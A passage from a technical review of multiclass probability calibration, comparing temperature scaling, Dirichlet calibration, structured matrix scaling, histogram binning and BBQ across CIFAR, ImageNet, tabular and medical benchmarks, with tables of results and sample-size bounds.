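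The test covered 14 convolutional networks, six for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 and two for the house numbers of SVHN. Kull and colleagues trained 11 of them and held out 5,000 training images for calibration, or 6,000 for SVHN. The other three came pretrained, so their 5,000 calibration images came from the test set. The comparison included vector scaling and matrix scaling with ODIR, both on the raw logits. It left out unpenalised matrix scaling, which had already performed very badly in 2017.

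The average ranks, where 1 is best and 6 is worst, were:

| Method | Log loss | Classwise-ECE | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix scaling, ODIR | 1.64 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Dirichlet, ODIR | 2.93 | 2.79 | 2.11 |
| Vector scaling | 3.14 | 2.29 | 3.25 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.50 | 3.71 | 4.14 |
| Dirichlet, L2 | 3.79 | 3.79 | 4.64 |
| No correction | 6.00 | 5.71 | 4.14 |

Dirichlet calibration with ODIR ranks ahead of temperature scaling in all three columns, although Kull and colleagues note that its lead was not statistically significant. Each method had the lower log loss on seven of the 14 networks. Dirichlet calibration had the lower classwise-ECE on 11, but temperature scaling had the better average rank on confidence-ECE, 2.79 against 3.43.

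Most of the draw comes from CIFAR-100. Dirichlet calibration with ODIR beat temperature scaling there on LeNet, a small early design, with a log loss of 2.490 against 2.650. On the other five networks, which are more modern, its log loss was slightly higher, by 0.002 to 0.020. The map's 10,100 parameters therefore did almost no harm on these networks, but brought no improvement over temperature scaling. Matrix scaling with ODIR did somewhat better, with a lower log loss than temperature scaling on 11 of the 14 networks.

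Plain L2 regularisation was not enough on CIFAR-100, where Dirichlet calibration with L2 did worse than temperature scaling on five of six networks. On the 40-layer DenseNet, it reached a log loss of 1.253, against 1.057 for temperature scaling, and raised the error rate from 30.0 to 33.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, where the map has only 110 parameters, Dirichlet calibration with L2 did better than temperature scaling on five of six networks and about as well as with ODIR. Kull and colleagues tuned and averaged the L2 and ODIR maps in the same way, so the difference between them on CIFAR-100 comes from the form of the penalty.

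### What the off-diagonal entries contribute

A penalty can prevent overfitting by effectively removing the parameters that cause it. To see whether ODIR had done this, Kull and colleagues took the fitted matrix-scaling maps, set every off-diagonal entry to zero and measured the log loss again. The log loss changed by less than 0.0001 on six of the 14 networks, so the penalty had pushed the off-diagonal entries there practically to zero. It rose on the other eight networks, and matrix scaling had also beaten vector scaling on all eight.

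To check that the result wasn't due to chance, they retrained seven of these eight networks on two new splits of the data. In the detailed results, matrix scaling beat vector scaling in 13 of the 14 reruns, though the paper reports that it did so in all of them. The exception was LeNet on CIFAR-10, where vector scaling was ahead by 0.0002.

Setting the off-diagonal entries to zero after the fit overstates how much they help, because the diagonal was fitted together with them. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, zeroing them raised the log loss from 1.051 to 1.068, but vector scaling, which fits its multipliers without any off-diagonal entries, reached 1.057. The entries therefore lowered the log loss by about 0.006 on this network, not 0.017. On LeNet with CIFAR-100, the difference was 0.030 when measured against vector scaling and 0.093 when measured by zeroing. In both reruns of a 152-layer ResNet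 on SVHN, zeroing the entries lowered the log loss by less than 0.001, so there the penalty had let them fit a little noise.

Kull and colleagues also note that on many deep networks the fitted Dirichlet map was very close to temperature scaling. The ODIR penalty can explain the small off-diagonal entries and offsets, but not the nearly equal diagonal entries, which it doesn't penalise. For those networks, the finding supports the other half of the 2017 argument, that the error itself is simple. Kull and colleagues left open which architectures and training methods produce networks that need only temperature scaling.

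### Structured matrix scaling

In *Structured Matrix Scaling*, Berta and colleagues treat recalibration as a second classification problem, with the k log-probabilities as inputs and very little data. Statistics already has standard tools for such problems. They wanted a single map that behaves like temperature scaling when data are scarce and like a full matrix when data are plentiful.

*Structured matrix scaling* (SMS) has two steps. The first fits a temperature and rescales the log-probabilities with it. Writing z for the rescaled log-probabilities, the second step fits

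g = softmax((I + diag(v) + M) z + b)

Here I is the identity matrix, v holds one adjustment per class to the diagonal, M holds the off-diagonal entries and b the offsets. With the default settings, the second step minimises

average log loss + (k/n) Σᵢ vᵢ² + (k/n) Σᵢ bᵢ² + (k(k − 1)/n) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Mᵢⱼ²

The three penalties pull v, M and b towards zero, so very strong penalties leave only the temperature, which is temperature scaling. By contrast, strong ODIR leaves k separate multipliers, and strong L2 leaves a uniform prediction. Leaving out M gives *structured vector scaling* (SVS), the same idea with 2k parameters.

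The temperature comes first because the effect of a penalty depends on how confident the classifier is. Suppose the map should change a class's score by 1. If the relevant log-probability is −10, this takes an entry of 0.1, whose square is 0.01. If the log-probability is −2, it takes an entry of 0.5, whose square is 0.25. The penalty for the same correction would be 25 times as large on the less confident classifier. Rescaling brings classifiers to a similar level of confidence, so the same set of penalties can be used for all of them.

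The penalty weights depend on the number of parameters in each group and on the size of the calibration set. When the objective is multiplied by n, the penalty on M becomes k(k − 1) Σ Mᵢⱼ², which is the same for any amount of data, while the total log loss grows with every example. This penalty amounts to a normal prior on each off-diagonal entry with a standard deviation of 1/√(2k(k − 1)), about 0.07 for ten classes and 0.007 for 100. With enough examples, the data outweigh the prior. ODIR's penalty, by contrast, keeps the same weight relative to the average loss however many examples there are, unless somebody retunes λ and μ.

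### Results on tabular data

Berta and colleagues tested SMS in the 1,365 tabular experiments mentioned earlier, 21 for each of 65 datasets. Dirichlet calibration had its fixed penalty of 0.001, and vector and matrix scaling ran without a penalty. The average changes on test data were:

| Method | Change in log loss | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0148 | −0.0024 |
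| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.0053 | −0.0032 |
| SVS | −0.0174 | −0.0034 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.0642 | +0.0018 |
| Dirichlet, fixed penalty | −0.0089 | −0.0023 |
| SMS | −0.0210 | −0.0046 |

Each step up in complexity made the average log loss worse without a penalty but better with the structured penalties. With these penalties, SMS improved the Brier score by nearly twice as much as temperature scaling did.

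Dirichlet calibration has a higher average log loss than temperature scaling, although it did better in the earlier rank test. A few large increases in log loss can outweigh many small decreases. For example, if a method lowers log loss by 0.02 on 60 datasets and raises it by 0.3 on five, its average log loss rises by about 0.005, although it helped on more than 90% of the datasets. Matrix scaling without a penalty was statistically tied with SVS in the ranking, although it made results worse on almost half the datasets. SMS was the only method that ranked significantly ahead of all the others, so its advantage does not depend on a few extreme cases.

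### The same networks in both papers

Berta and colleagues also ran their methods on network outputs that Kull and colleagues had published. The temperature-scaling results in the two papers differ by no more than 0.001 on the five CIFAR-100 networks they share, so it is reasonable to compare the other results across papers. The table gives changes in log loss. The temperature scaling and tuned ODIR results come from Kull and colleagues, and the rest from Berta and colleagues. "SD" marks a network trained with stochastic depth, which skips layers at random during training.

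| Network | Temperature | Dirichlet, tuned ODIR | Matrix scaling, tuned ODIR | SMS, default | Dirichlet, fixed 0.001 | Matrix scaling, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40 | −0.960 | −0.958 | −0.967 | −0.970 | +1.075 | +28.982 |
| LeNet | −0.134 | −0.294 | −0.297 | −0.273 | +0.166 | +8.204 |
| ResNet-110 | −0.602 | −0.598 | −0.620 | −0.608 | +0.400 | +35.361 |
| ResNet-110 SD | −0.410 | −0.408 | −0.425 | −0.437 | +1.201 | +37.586 |
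| Wide ResNet-32 | −0.858 | −0.849 | −0.869 | −0.869 | +0.540 | +25.516 |

On the DenseNet, the uncorrected log loss was 2.017. Dirichlet calibration with tuned ODIR lowered it to 1.059, close to temperature scaling's 1.057. Dirichlet calibration with a fixed penalty of 0.001 raised it to 3.09, and the unpenalised matrix to 31. Berta and colleagues conclude that the regularisation of Dirichlet calibration fails to prevent overfitting on CIFAR-100. This is true of the version they ran, but Kull and colleagues had recommended tuning the penalty for each dataset, and their tuned version did not fail.

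The value of 0.001 was a poor choice for 100 classes. Berta and colleagues took it from the supplement to the 2019 paper as the recommended default. The preference for 0.001 and lower values reported there concerns the plain L2 penalty on tabular classifiers with at most 15 classes. The next table shows what each penalty charges per squared off-diagonal entry:

| Classes | Calibration examples | SMS, default | L2 at 0.001 | ODIR at λ = 0.001 |
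|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.00017 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.000011 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1.98 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |

For 100 classes, the default penalty in SMS is about 2,000 times that of L2 and 20 million times that of ODIR at the same nominal strength. To match it, ODIR would need a λ of about 20,000. The comparison is rough because SMS works on rescaled log-probabilities, but rescaling cannot explain differences this large.

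This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results, where the fixed penalty changed the outcome by at most 0.005 compared with no penalty, and neither version did much harm. On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty made a large difference, probably because a matrix with twice as many parameters as there are calibration images can classify nearly all of those images correctly. Without a penalty, the loss then keeps falling as the matrix entries grow, and any penalty prevents this.

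Averaging five maps also helps. The negative logarithm is convex, so the log loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss of the separate predictions. If four maps give the true class a probability of 0.5 and the fifth gives it one in a million, their losses average 3.32, but the averaged probability is 0.4, with a loss of 0.92. Averaging therefore limits the loss from rare, extremely wrong predictions, which cause most of the harm from an overfitted matrix. It doesn't remove that loss entirely, because any two of the five fits share three quarters of their data and will often make the same mistake.

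The L2 results roughly show how much tuning and averaging help without the right form of penalty. Dirichlet calibration with L2 used both and reached 1.253 on the DenseNet, much better than 3.09 but still clearly worse than 1.059. Neither paper reports a single tuned map without averaging, so how much each contributed is unknown. The software may also matter, because Kull and colleagues fitted their maps in Keras, a general library for training neural networks, and an iterative fit that stops before converging also keeps the entries small.

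Tuned ODIR and default SMS perform similarly in the table. Among methods that work on log-probabilities, SMS beat Dirichlet calibration with tuned ODIR on four of the five networks, by 0.010 to 0.029, and lost on LeNet by 0.021. Matrix scaling with tuned ODIR, which uses the raw logits, beat SMS on two networks, lost on two and tied on one. The default penalties may be too strong for LeNet, where SVS lowered log loss by 0.219 and vector scaling with no penalty lowered it by 0.266.

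### How the default penalties were chosen

Because the method needs no tuning, its performance depends on its defaults, and the appendix to *Structured Matrix Scaling* explains how these were chosen. Berta and colleagues started with every adjustable constant set to one, which gives the objective above. They then searched for better values on the same 65 datasets used for the main results. They sorted the datasets by how much temperature scaling improved the Brier score, put every other one into a search group of 33 and kept the remaining 32 as a control group.

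The search varied the power of the group size in each penalty (from −1 to 1), the power of n by which the penalty is divided (from 0.5 to 2), and a separate weight for each of the three groups (from 0.01 to 100). An automatic search program looked for the combination with the best average Brier score over the 693 experiments in the search group. The winning settings beat the all-ones defaults on the search group but performed about the same on the control group, so Berta and colleagues kept the defaults.

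The main results cover all 65 datasets, including the 33 used in the search. This overlap matters less than it would have with the settings that won the search, because the all-ones values were fixed beforehand. Data did inform some choices, such as the squared penalty, which had given more stable results than two alternatives that set parameters exactly to zero. The CIFAR networks were not used in the search or in these choices, so their results are a cleaner test of the defaults, though they cover only two image collections.

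The search also produced evidence against ODIR's division by the group size, which amounts to multiplying the penalty by the group size to the power of −1. Positive powers, which penalise each entry more when there are more entries, generally did better than negative ones. But the choice of power matters only if the same λ is used for many datasets. If λ is tuned for each dataset, dividing by k(k − 1) only rescales λ, and a sufficiently wide search finds the same map either way.

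The control group shows only that one common setting, tuned across many datasets, is no better than the defaults on average. The LeNet results suggest that tuning the penalties of SMS for each dataset could sometimes help, but the control group does not measure this.

### Fitting time

Berta and colleagues fitted SMS roughly 70 times faster than Dirichlet calibration on a laptop processor. Tuning multiplies the fitting time, since a search over ten values of λ and ten of μ with five-fold cross-validation takes 500 fits for every classifier.

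Part of the fitting time depends on the algorithm. Newton's method needs few steps, but each step uses the matrix of second derivatives, which has about 102 million entries for 10,100 parameters. Kull and colleagues recommend Newton's method only for small numbers of classes. The standard solver for SMS, L-BFGS, approximates this matrix from its most recent steps and never stores it in full. If SMS were always 70 times faster, 500 fits of it would take about as long as seven of Dirichlet calibration, so tuning SMS is practical in most settings.

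The effort of tuning affects how people use Dirichlet calibration. By default, PyHealth, a software library for medical machine learning, sets the penalty strength to 0.001, and TorchUncertainty, another library, leaves both ODIR strengths unset. A user who accepts these defaults on a problem with many classes is not using the method that Kull and colleagues tested.

### A million parameters

ImageNet is a harder test because the full matrix has just over a million parameters. Matrix scaling had failed to converge there in 2017, and Berta and colleagues did not attempt it. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, fitted Dirichlet calibration with ODIR to a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network. They calibrated on 70 per cent of the validation images, about 35,000, so there were about 29 parameters for each image. They tuned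 the penalty over 80 runs to minimise the log loss.

With a tuned penalty, the full-matrix map did not overfit badly, despite having a million parameters. Over ten random splits, it lowered the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.213, while temperature scaling reached 0.216. The difference is small but larger than the margins of error, which are about 0.001 for each. Vector scaling, with 2,000 parameters, scored 0.227, slightly worse than no correction. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the number of parameters decides whether a map overfits.

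Other results are less favourable. *Probability Bounding* (Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues, 2025) also applied Dirichlet calibration to a vision transformer on ImageNet, but with 10,000 calibration images. Dirichlet calibration gave a confidence-ECE of 5.07 per cent, compared with 3.77 for temperature scaling and 5.60 with no correction, and raised the error rate from 18.94 to 19.17 per cent. On a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the error rate rose by more than a percentage point. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) reports much greater harm on CIFAR-100, where Dirichlet calibration raised the log loss from 2.34 to 3.39. It suggests that the likely causes are the large number of parameters, uneven class sizes and the small number of examples per class.

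These results rule out the strong claim of 2017, because a regularised full matrix has matched or beaten temperature scaling with 100 and with 1,000 classes. They do not show which penalty is better, because Berta and colleagues compared SMS with an untuned version of Dirichlet calibration, and Kull and colleagues did not compare ODIR with a penalty that shrinks towards temperature scaling.

A fair comparison of ODIR and SMS would have to tune both penalties on the same calibration data, with the same inputs, solver and number of trials, and report each with and without averaging over folds. The published CIFAR outputs would be enough for a first attempt. If tuned ODIR performed as well as tuned SMS, the advantage of SMS would lie in its defaults and speed. If SMS still performed better, the more likely reason would be that its penalties pull the solution towards a single temperature, which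 is close to the right answer for many deep networks.

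## How much calibration data each method needs

More calibration data reduces overfitting but does not help a calibration map that is too simple to correct the error, so the best map depends on the amount of data. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), a study of temperature scaling, describes matrix scaling as "generally trickier to fit on small calibration sets" because it has so many more parameters. Whether a calibration set is small in this sense depends on the number of classes and on how much error remains after temperature scaling.

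### Parameters per example

Classical statistics gives a rough price for each parameter. Suppose a family of maps has d effective parameters and contains the right map. If there are many more examples than parameters, an unpenalised fit to n examples has an expected log loss on new data that exceeds the right map's by about

d/(2n)

For 5,000 calibration examples, this gives:

| Map | Classes | Parameters | Examples per parameter | Expected cost in log loss |
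|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | any | 1 | 5,000 | 0.0001 |
| Full matrix | 10 | 110 | 45 | 0.01 |
| Vector scaling | 100 | 200 | 25 | 0.02 |
| Full matrix | 100 | 10,100 | 0.5 | formula fails |
| Full matrix | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 0.005 | formula fails |

The formula fails in the last two rows because there are more parameters than examples.

The CIFAR-10 results in *Structured Matrix Scaling* fit this estimate. With ten classes, the matrix has 98 more effective parameters than a single temperature, which should raise the log loss by about 0.01. Berta and colleagues found that on four of the five networks, log loss was 0.002 to 0.012 higher with unpenalised matrix scaling than with temperature scaling. On LeNet, matrix scaling lowered the log loss by 0.077, while temperature scaling lowered it by 0.023.

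We can guess from these numbers how many examples the matrix needs to outperform the temperature. Suppose the best matrix would lower the log loss by g more than the best temperature. Estimating the extra parameters raises the log loss by 98/(2n), so the two methods break even when n = 49/g. On LeNet, the matrix's log loss was 0.054 lower even after an increase of about 0.010 from estimation, so g is about 0.064 and the break-even point is near 800 examples. On the DenseNet, the matrix's log loss was 0.003 higher, so g is about 0.007 and the break-even point is near 7,000. Both figures are rough, especially the second, which depends on a tiny difference between two test results. Still, the two networks seem to need very different amounts of data, even though they have the same ten classes.

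With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 9,998 more effective parameters than temperature scaling. Without a penalty, it breaks even at n = 4,999/g calibration images, where g is its advantage over temperature scaling with unlimited data. On the CIFAR-100 LeNet, matrix scaling with a tuned ODIR penalty beat temperature scaling by 0.163. If g is at least that large, an unpenalised matrix would need up to 31,000 images to break even. On the DenseNet, where SMS led by 0.009, it could need more than half a million. The penalised maps achieved these gains with 5,000 images, so a suitable penalty can greatly reduce the data needed.

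### Noise in the bins

Histogram binning estimates a separate rate for each bin instead of fitting a matrix. If the true rate in a bin is 0.8 and the bin holds 50 examples, the observed rate has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 0.057. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 400 examples per bin, so a calibration set of 5,000 could support about 12 such bins.

A calibration set that is large enough for a two-class problem may be too small for one-vs-rest BBQ, because each class has only a fraction of the examples as positives. With 5,000 examples from 100 equally frequent classes, BBQ gets 50 positives and 4,950 negatives for each class. It averages histograms with roughly a tenth of the cube root of the number of examples up to ten times that cube root, which here means from 2 up to 171 bins. In the finest histogram, each bin holds about 29 examples, and at least 121 bins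 contain no positives because there are only 50 to go around.

A different problem with the coarse histograms is that they cannot return high probabilities. With B equal-frequency bins, the top bin holds 5,000/B examples, at most 50 of which are positive, so its fraction of positives cannot exceed B/100. With 17 bins, even a perfect classifier's most confident predictions are mapped to only 0.17. Only histograms with about 100 bins or more can return a probability close to 1.

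If the classifier is good, the marginal likelihood will usually favour BBQ's fine histograms, but their top bins hold only 29 to 50 examples. No histogram in the range has a boundary within the 29 highest scores, so these always get one shared value. The classifier predicts each class for an average of 50 of the 5,000 images, so BBQ gives roughly the more confident half of them the same probability. Dividing by the sum over all classes can raise a rate that is too low, but the size of the increase is not fitted to the data.

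The limit gets stricter as classes are added. Guo and colleagues had 25,000 calibration images for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With BBQ's original range, the finest histogram would have 292 bins of at least 85 images each. At most about 25 images in a bin could be positive, so no class could get a rate above 0.3 before the division. This may partly explain why BBQ more than doubled one network's error rate on ImageNet. Isotonic regression avoids this limit because its bins can have any size.

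### Sample bounds

To justify BBQ's range of bins, Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues cite results showing that a histogram classifier with fixed-width bins is minimax when the number of bins grows in proportion to n^(1/3). This means that no other method's worst-case error shrinks faster as data accumulate. The results assume a Lipschitz decision boundary, which roughly means one without arbitrarily steep changes. They offer limited guidance for calibration because they concern which class to predict, while BBQ has to estimate probabilities.

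Sun and colleagues' bound, B/n + K²/B², concerns probabilities. If B grows in proportion to n^(1/3), both terms shrink in proportion to n^(−2/3). The squared error of a map with a fixed number of parameters shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, if its family contains the right map. Cutting the squared error to a tenth takes ten times as much data for such a map and about 32 times as much for binning. If the family does not contain the right map, its error stops falling at some point, and binning eventually becomes more accurate.

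Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, made a similar comparison for a chosen calibration error ε, measured as the root mean square gap between the predicted and actual probabilities. Apart from constants and logarithms, their results are:

| Method | Examples needed | For B = 100 and ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | B/ε² | 40,000 |
| Scaling | 1/ε² | 400 |
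| Scaling-binning | B + 1/ε² | 500 |

Scaling here means fitting a smooth function with few parameters, as Platt scaling and temperature scaling do. The last column omits constants, so it is only useful for comparing the methods.

Kumar and colleagues proposed *scaling-binning*, which splits the calibration set into three parts. It fits a smooth function g on the first part, uses the second to place bin boundaries so that each bin holds equally many values of g, and uses the third to calculate the average of g in each bin. The method outputs this average, whereas histogram binning outputs the average label.

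The values of g in a bin are much closer together than the labels, which are all 0 or 1. If g ranges from 0.78 to 0.82 in a bin with 50 examples, its values have a standard deviation of at most 0.02, so their average has a standard error below 0.003, compared with 0.057 for the average label. The second and third steps do not use labels, so they can use unlabelled inputs.

The theorem behind the last row of the table requires that the family of functions has finitely many parameters and that each function is one-to-one, along with several smoothness conditions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared calibration error is then at most

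2 × (smallest squared error in the family) + ε²

if n is at least c(B log B + (log B)/ε²). If the best function in the family has an error of 0.03, the theorem cannot guarantee anything below √2 × 0.03, or 0.042. The constant c also depends on the family in a way that the theorem does not specify, and Kumar and colleagues list its dependence on the number of parameters as an open problem. The bound therefore does not show how many examples a 100-by-100 matrix needs.

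Kumar and colleagues tested scaling-binning with little data by recalibrating a network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, treating each class separately. With 100 bins per class, or ten images per bin, scaling-binning had a 35 per cent lower calibration error than histogram binning. In synthetic tests, the squared error of histogram binning grew almost in proportion to the number of bins, while that of scaling-binning hardly changed. Doubling the data roughly halved the squared error of both methods.

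### Guarantees without assumptions about the data

The bounds for scaling depend on having chosen a suitable family. Gupta and Ramdas, in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, proved a guarantee for histogram binning that holds for any classifier and any distribution of the data. It requires only that the calibration examples and the new inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, and that no two scores are tied, which a little random noise can ensure. With probability at least 1 − α, the fitted rate in every bin is then within

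ε = √( log(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

of the true rate, where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. This applies to a version of the method that leaves the examples on the bin boundaries out of the averages, which makes almost no practical difference.

For α = 0.1, Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 examples, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, with guaranteed errors of at most 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06 respectively. These are worst-case bounds that hold for all bins at once. The expected error averaged over inputs is smaller, at most about √(B/(2n)) for B bins and n examples, which is 0.03 for 10 bins and 5,000 examples.

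An earlier guarantee, in *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020), covered a version of histogram binning that places the boundaries with one half of the data and estimates the rates with the other. Gupta and Ramdas calculated how many examples each guarantee requires for ten bins if a new prediction is to be within 0.1 of the true rate with probability 0.9. They then measured how many were enough on a dataset of credit-card defaults:

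| Version | Required by the theory | Enough on the credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Separate halves | about 17,500 | 1,000 |
| All data for both steps | 1,500 | 500 |

The newer guarantee is close enough to actual performance to be useful for planning, but it applies to a single histogram with a number of bins chosen in advance. It does not cover BBQ, because BBQ uses the labels to weight its histograms.

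### Whether the remaining error can be checked

One argument for binning is that, although it needs more data, its remaining error can be measured. A histogram with ten bins has only ten possible outputs, so one can collect new examples for each output, compare the observed rate with the predicted one, and calculate how far the true rate could be from the prediction.

A smooth map gives nearly every input a different output, so one has to group outputs before comparing them with labels, and errors within a group can cancel. Suppose a map returns values between 0.70 and 0.72 for a group of inputs. If half of them have a true probability of 0.50 and the other half 0.92, the average is 0.71 and the group looks calibrated. Kumar and colleagues showed that for any set of bins and any continuous one-to-one map, some distribution gives a measured error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.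 They also found that the measured error of a recalibrated network on CIFAR-10 rose when they used more bins. The 2020 paper on distribution-free classification shows more generally that any method with a distribution-free guarantee that tightens towards zero as data accumulate must have a countable set of outputs, which rules out all smooth maps.

This argument is correct but has limited practical importance. The hidden error can be large only if true probabilities differ sharply between inputs with almost identical scores. Most people would consider that unlikely for a trained classifier, although no finite dataset can rule it out. The guarantee also covers only calibration. With a single bin and 150 examples, histogram binning is within 0.1 of the true frequency with probability 0.9, even though it returns the same value for every input.

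BBQ loses much of this advantage because it averages histograms with different bin boundaries. With 5,000 sorted scores, histograms of 2 to 171 bins have boundaries at thousands of different places. Unless one histogram gets nearly all the weight, the averaged map has so many different outputs that few test examples share any one of them, so checking its calibration requires grouping examples, as with a smooth map. Scaling-binning keeps the advantage because it has only B outputs.

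### Experiments with different amounts of data

The most direct evidence comes from fitting the same maps on calibration sets of different sizes. Zhang, Kailkhura and Han (2020) did this in *Mix-n-Match*, using between 128 and 10,000 examples on CIFAR and up to 45,000 on ImageNet. They argued that no existing method met all three of their goals, which were to preserve accuracy, need little data and correct complicated errors.

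One of their proposals, *ensemble temperature scaling*, averages three predictions:

q = w₁ × softmax(z/T) + w₂ × softmax(z) + w₃ × (1/k, …, 1/k)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are non-negative and sum to one. They apply, in order, to the temperature-scaled prediction, the classifier's original output and a uniform prediction. For example, an original prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.52, 0.28, 0.20) at T = 2, and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a combined prediction of about (0.56, 0.26, 0.18). The first two predictions rank the classes in the same order and the third treats them equally, so the predicted class stays the same as long as w₁ or w₂ is positive. The uniform part also keeps every probability at or above w₃/k, where k is the number of classes, which limits the log loss on confident mistakes.

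The map has three free parameters for any number of classes, so by the rough formula above its noise would add only 0.0003 to the loss at 5,000 examples and 0.012 at 128. Zhang and colleagues also applied methods one after another and concluded that this made much better use of the data. Their learning curves cover temperature scaling, ensemble temperature scaling and several versions of isotonic regression, but not BBQ or Dirichlet calibration with ODIR, the latter of which they tested only at fixed sizes.

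Two studies from 2026 varied the size of the calibration set for other calibration methods. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) refitted three methods on random subsets of a 5,000-image CIFAR-10 calibration set, five times for each size. With all 5,000 images, temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.0106, and two more flexible, two-dimensional methods had 0.0103 and 0.0114. As the set shrank, the ECE of the flexible methods more than tripled, to about 0.035, while that of temperature scaling rose less steeply. The experiment used a single trained network, and neither flexible method was clearly better than temperature scaling even with all the data.

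*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied matrix scaling to language models answering 1,000 multiple-choice questions. With four options, the map has 20 parameters. The ECE fell quickly as the calibration set grew from 50 to between 150 and 200 questions, then levelled off or fluctuated, so about ten examples per parameter were enough here. At 50 questions, the fitted matrix for one model was far from the identity, a sign of overfitting.

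The later fluctuations probably occurred because the test set shrank as the calibration set grew. For a model trained to agree with its users, the ECE was 0.042 with 200 calibration questions but 0.066 with 500, which left only 500 questions for testing.

*Structured Matrix Scaling* provides broader but less direct evidence. Berta and colleagues split their 65 multi-class tabular datasets into four groups of about 16 by number of calibration examples. Structured matrix scaling (SMS) had the best average rank in every group, including the one with the least data. It also ranked best in all four groups when they split the datasets by number of classes instead. The rank of unpenalised matrix scaling varied widely between groups. On the two-class datasets, quadratic scaling outperformed temperature scaling only on the larger calibration sets.

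These comparisons are between different datasets, so the groups may also differ in the number of classes or the kind of error. They are still evidence against the simple rule of using a single temperature when the calibration set is small. The full matrix was competitive without a large calibration set when it was fitted with penalties that weaken as data accumulate.

The number of classes, k, matters for one-vs-rest methods too. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues compared SMS with the best one-vs-rest method, which fits a smooth curve to each class. SMS won fewer than half the comparisons on datasets with three classes, but its share rose considerably once they included datasets with four, five and six classes, even though its number of parameters grows with the square of k. Its penalty also becomes stricter as k grows, and it fits all the class probabilities together instead of fitting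 a separate curve to each class.

No study appears to have varied the size of one calibration set to find where BBQ, or Dirichlet calibration with a tuned penalty, starts to outperform temperature scaling. The estimates of 800 and 7,000 examples above are for an unpenalised matrix with ten classes. A tuned penalty should reduce the number of examples needed, but the published results do not show by how much. This would be simple to test by dividing the network outputs that Kull and colleagues released into smaller calibration sets.

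### Rare classes and related examples

A large calibration set can still contain few examples of a particular class. In vector and matrix scaling, each class has an offset that shifts its log-odds. The standard error of an unpenalised offset is at least about 1/√m, where m is the number of calibration examples from that class. For 50 examples this minimum is 0.14, or an error of about 15 per cent in the odds. For 15 examples, roughly what Guo and colleagues had for each bird species, it is 0.26, or 30 per cent. The standard error is further above the minimum if the classifier separates the classes well, because clear-cut examples carry little information about the offset.

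If a class is missing from the calibration set, an unpenalised fit lowers its offset without limit, and the probability of that class approaches zero. The first new example of the class then has a very large log loss. Temperature scaling avoids this because all classes share one parameter, but for the same reason it cannot correct an error specific to the rare class. SMS falls between the two. Its penalty is equally strong for every class, so a class with few examples stays closer to its temperature-scaled probability. Berta and colleagues expect regularisation to help even more on unbalanced datasets, but did not test this separately.

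The number of examples can also overstate the amount of information when examples are related. *Taking a Step Back with KCal* (2022) tested calibration maps on medical recordings, with many recordings from each patient. The table gives the classwise error in per cent for two ways of splitting the data:

| Dataset and split | Uncorrected | Temperature | Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain waves (IIIC), random | 7.96 | 8.96 | 2.24 |
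| Brain waves (IIIC), by patient | 8.07 | 8.97 | 5.13 |
| Sleep (ISRUC), random | 4.49 | 5.17 | 2.71 |
| Sleep (ISRUC), by patient | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.18 |

With random splits, Dirichlet calibration performed far better, and temperature scaling increased the classwise error. When the split kept all of a patient's recordings together, Dirichlet calibration lost about half of its advantage on the brain-wave data and most of it on the sleep data. Its results also varied much more between runs. The matrix had probably partly fitted the peculiarities of individual patients, which helps only if the same patients appear in the test set. For a hospital using the classifier on new patients, the number of patients in the calibration set may matter more than the number of recordings.

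### Reusing the calibration set

Because labelled data are scarce, practitioners often use the same held-out set for early stopping (ending training when the held-out loss stops improving), then to choose between versions of the model, and finally to fit the calibration map. The first two steps favour models that happen to do well on this set. The chosen model therefore looks slightly better on it than on new data, and the fitted temperature is likely to be slightly too low.

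Berta and colleagues reused held-out data for calibration in their tabular experiments. For most kinds of model, they used the same data to decide when to stop training, to choose among about 200 configurations, and to calibrate the model. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting but point out that recalibration still brought substantial gains on separate test data. Reuse therefore did not cancel the benefit, but they did not test how much larger the gain would have been with fresh calibration data.

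Their calibration sets were as large as possible because they came from an eight-part variant of Platt's splitting scheme. Each model trains on seven parts and predicts the eighth, so the combined predictions cover every training example. This requires eight training runs, which is practical for most tabular models but rarely for a large network.

Reuse also invalidates the distribution-free guarantee for histogram binning. Gupta and Ramdas assume the classifier is fixed before the calibration examples are drawn. If those examples were used to choose the classifier, its scores depend on them, and the formula for ε no longer applies.

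## How the verdict depends on the measure

ECE compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed rate of positives, while a proper score also depends on how well the predictions separate the classes, so a calibration map can improve one and worsen the other. Suppose a classifier gives half of all inputs a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.8, and the true rates of positives are 0.55 and 0.85. Each prediction is off by 0.05, so the ECE is 0.05. A map that merges both groups into one bin returns the overall rate of 0.7 for every input, which lowers the ECE to zero but raises the Brier score, computed on the positive class alone, from 0.19 to 0.21.

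| Outputs for the two groups | ECE | Calibration part of Brier score | Refinement part | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
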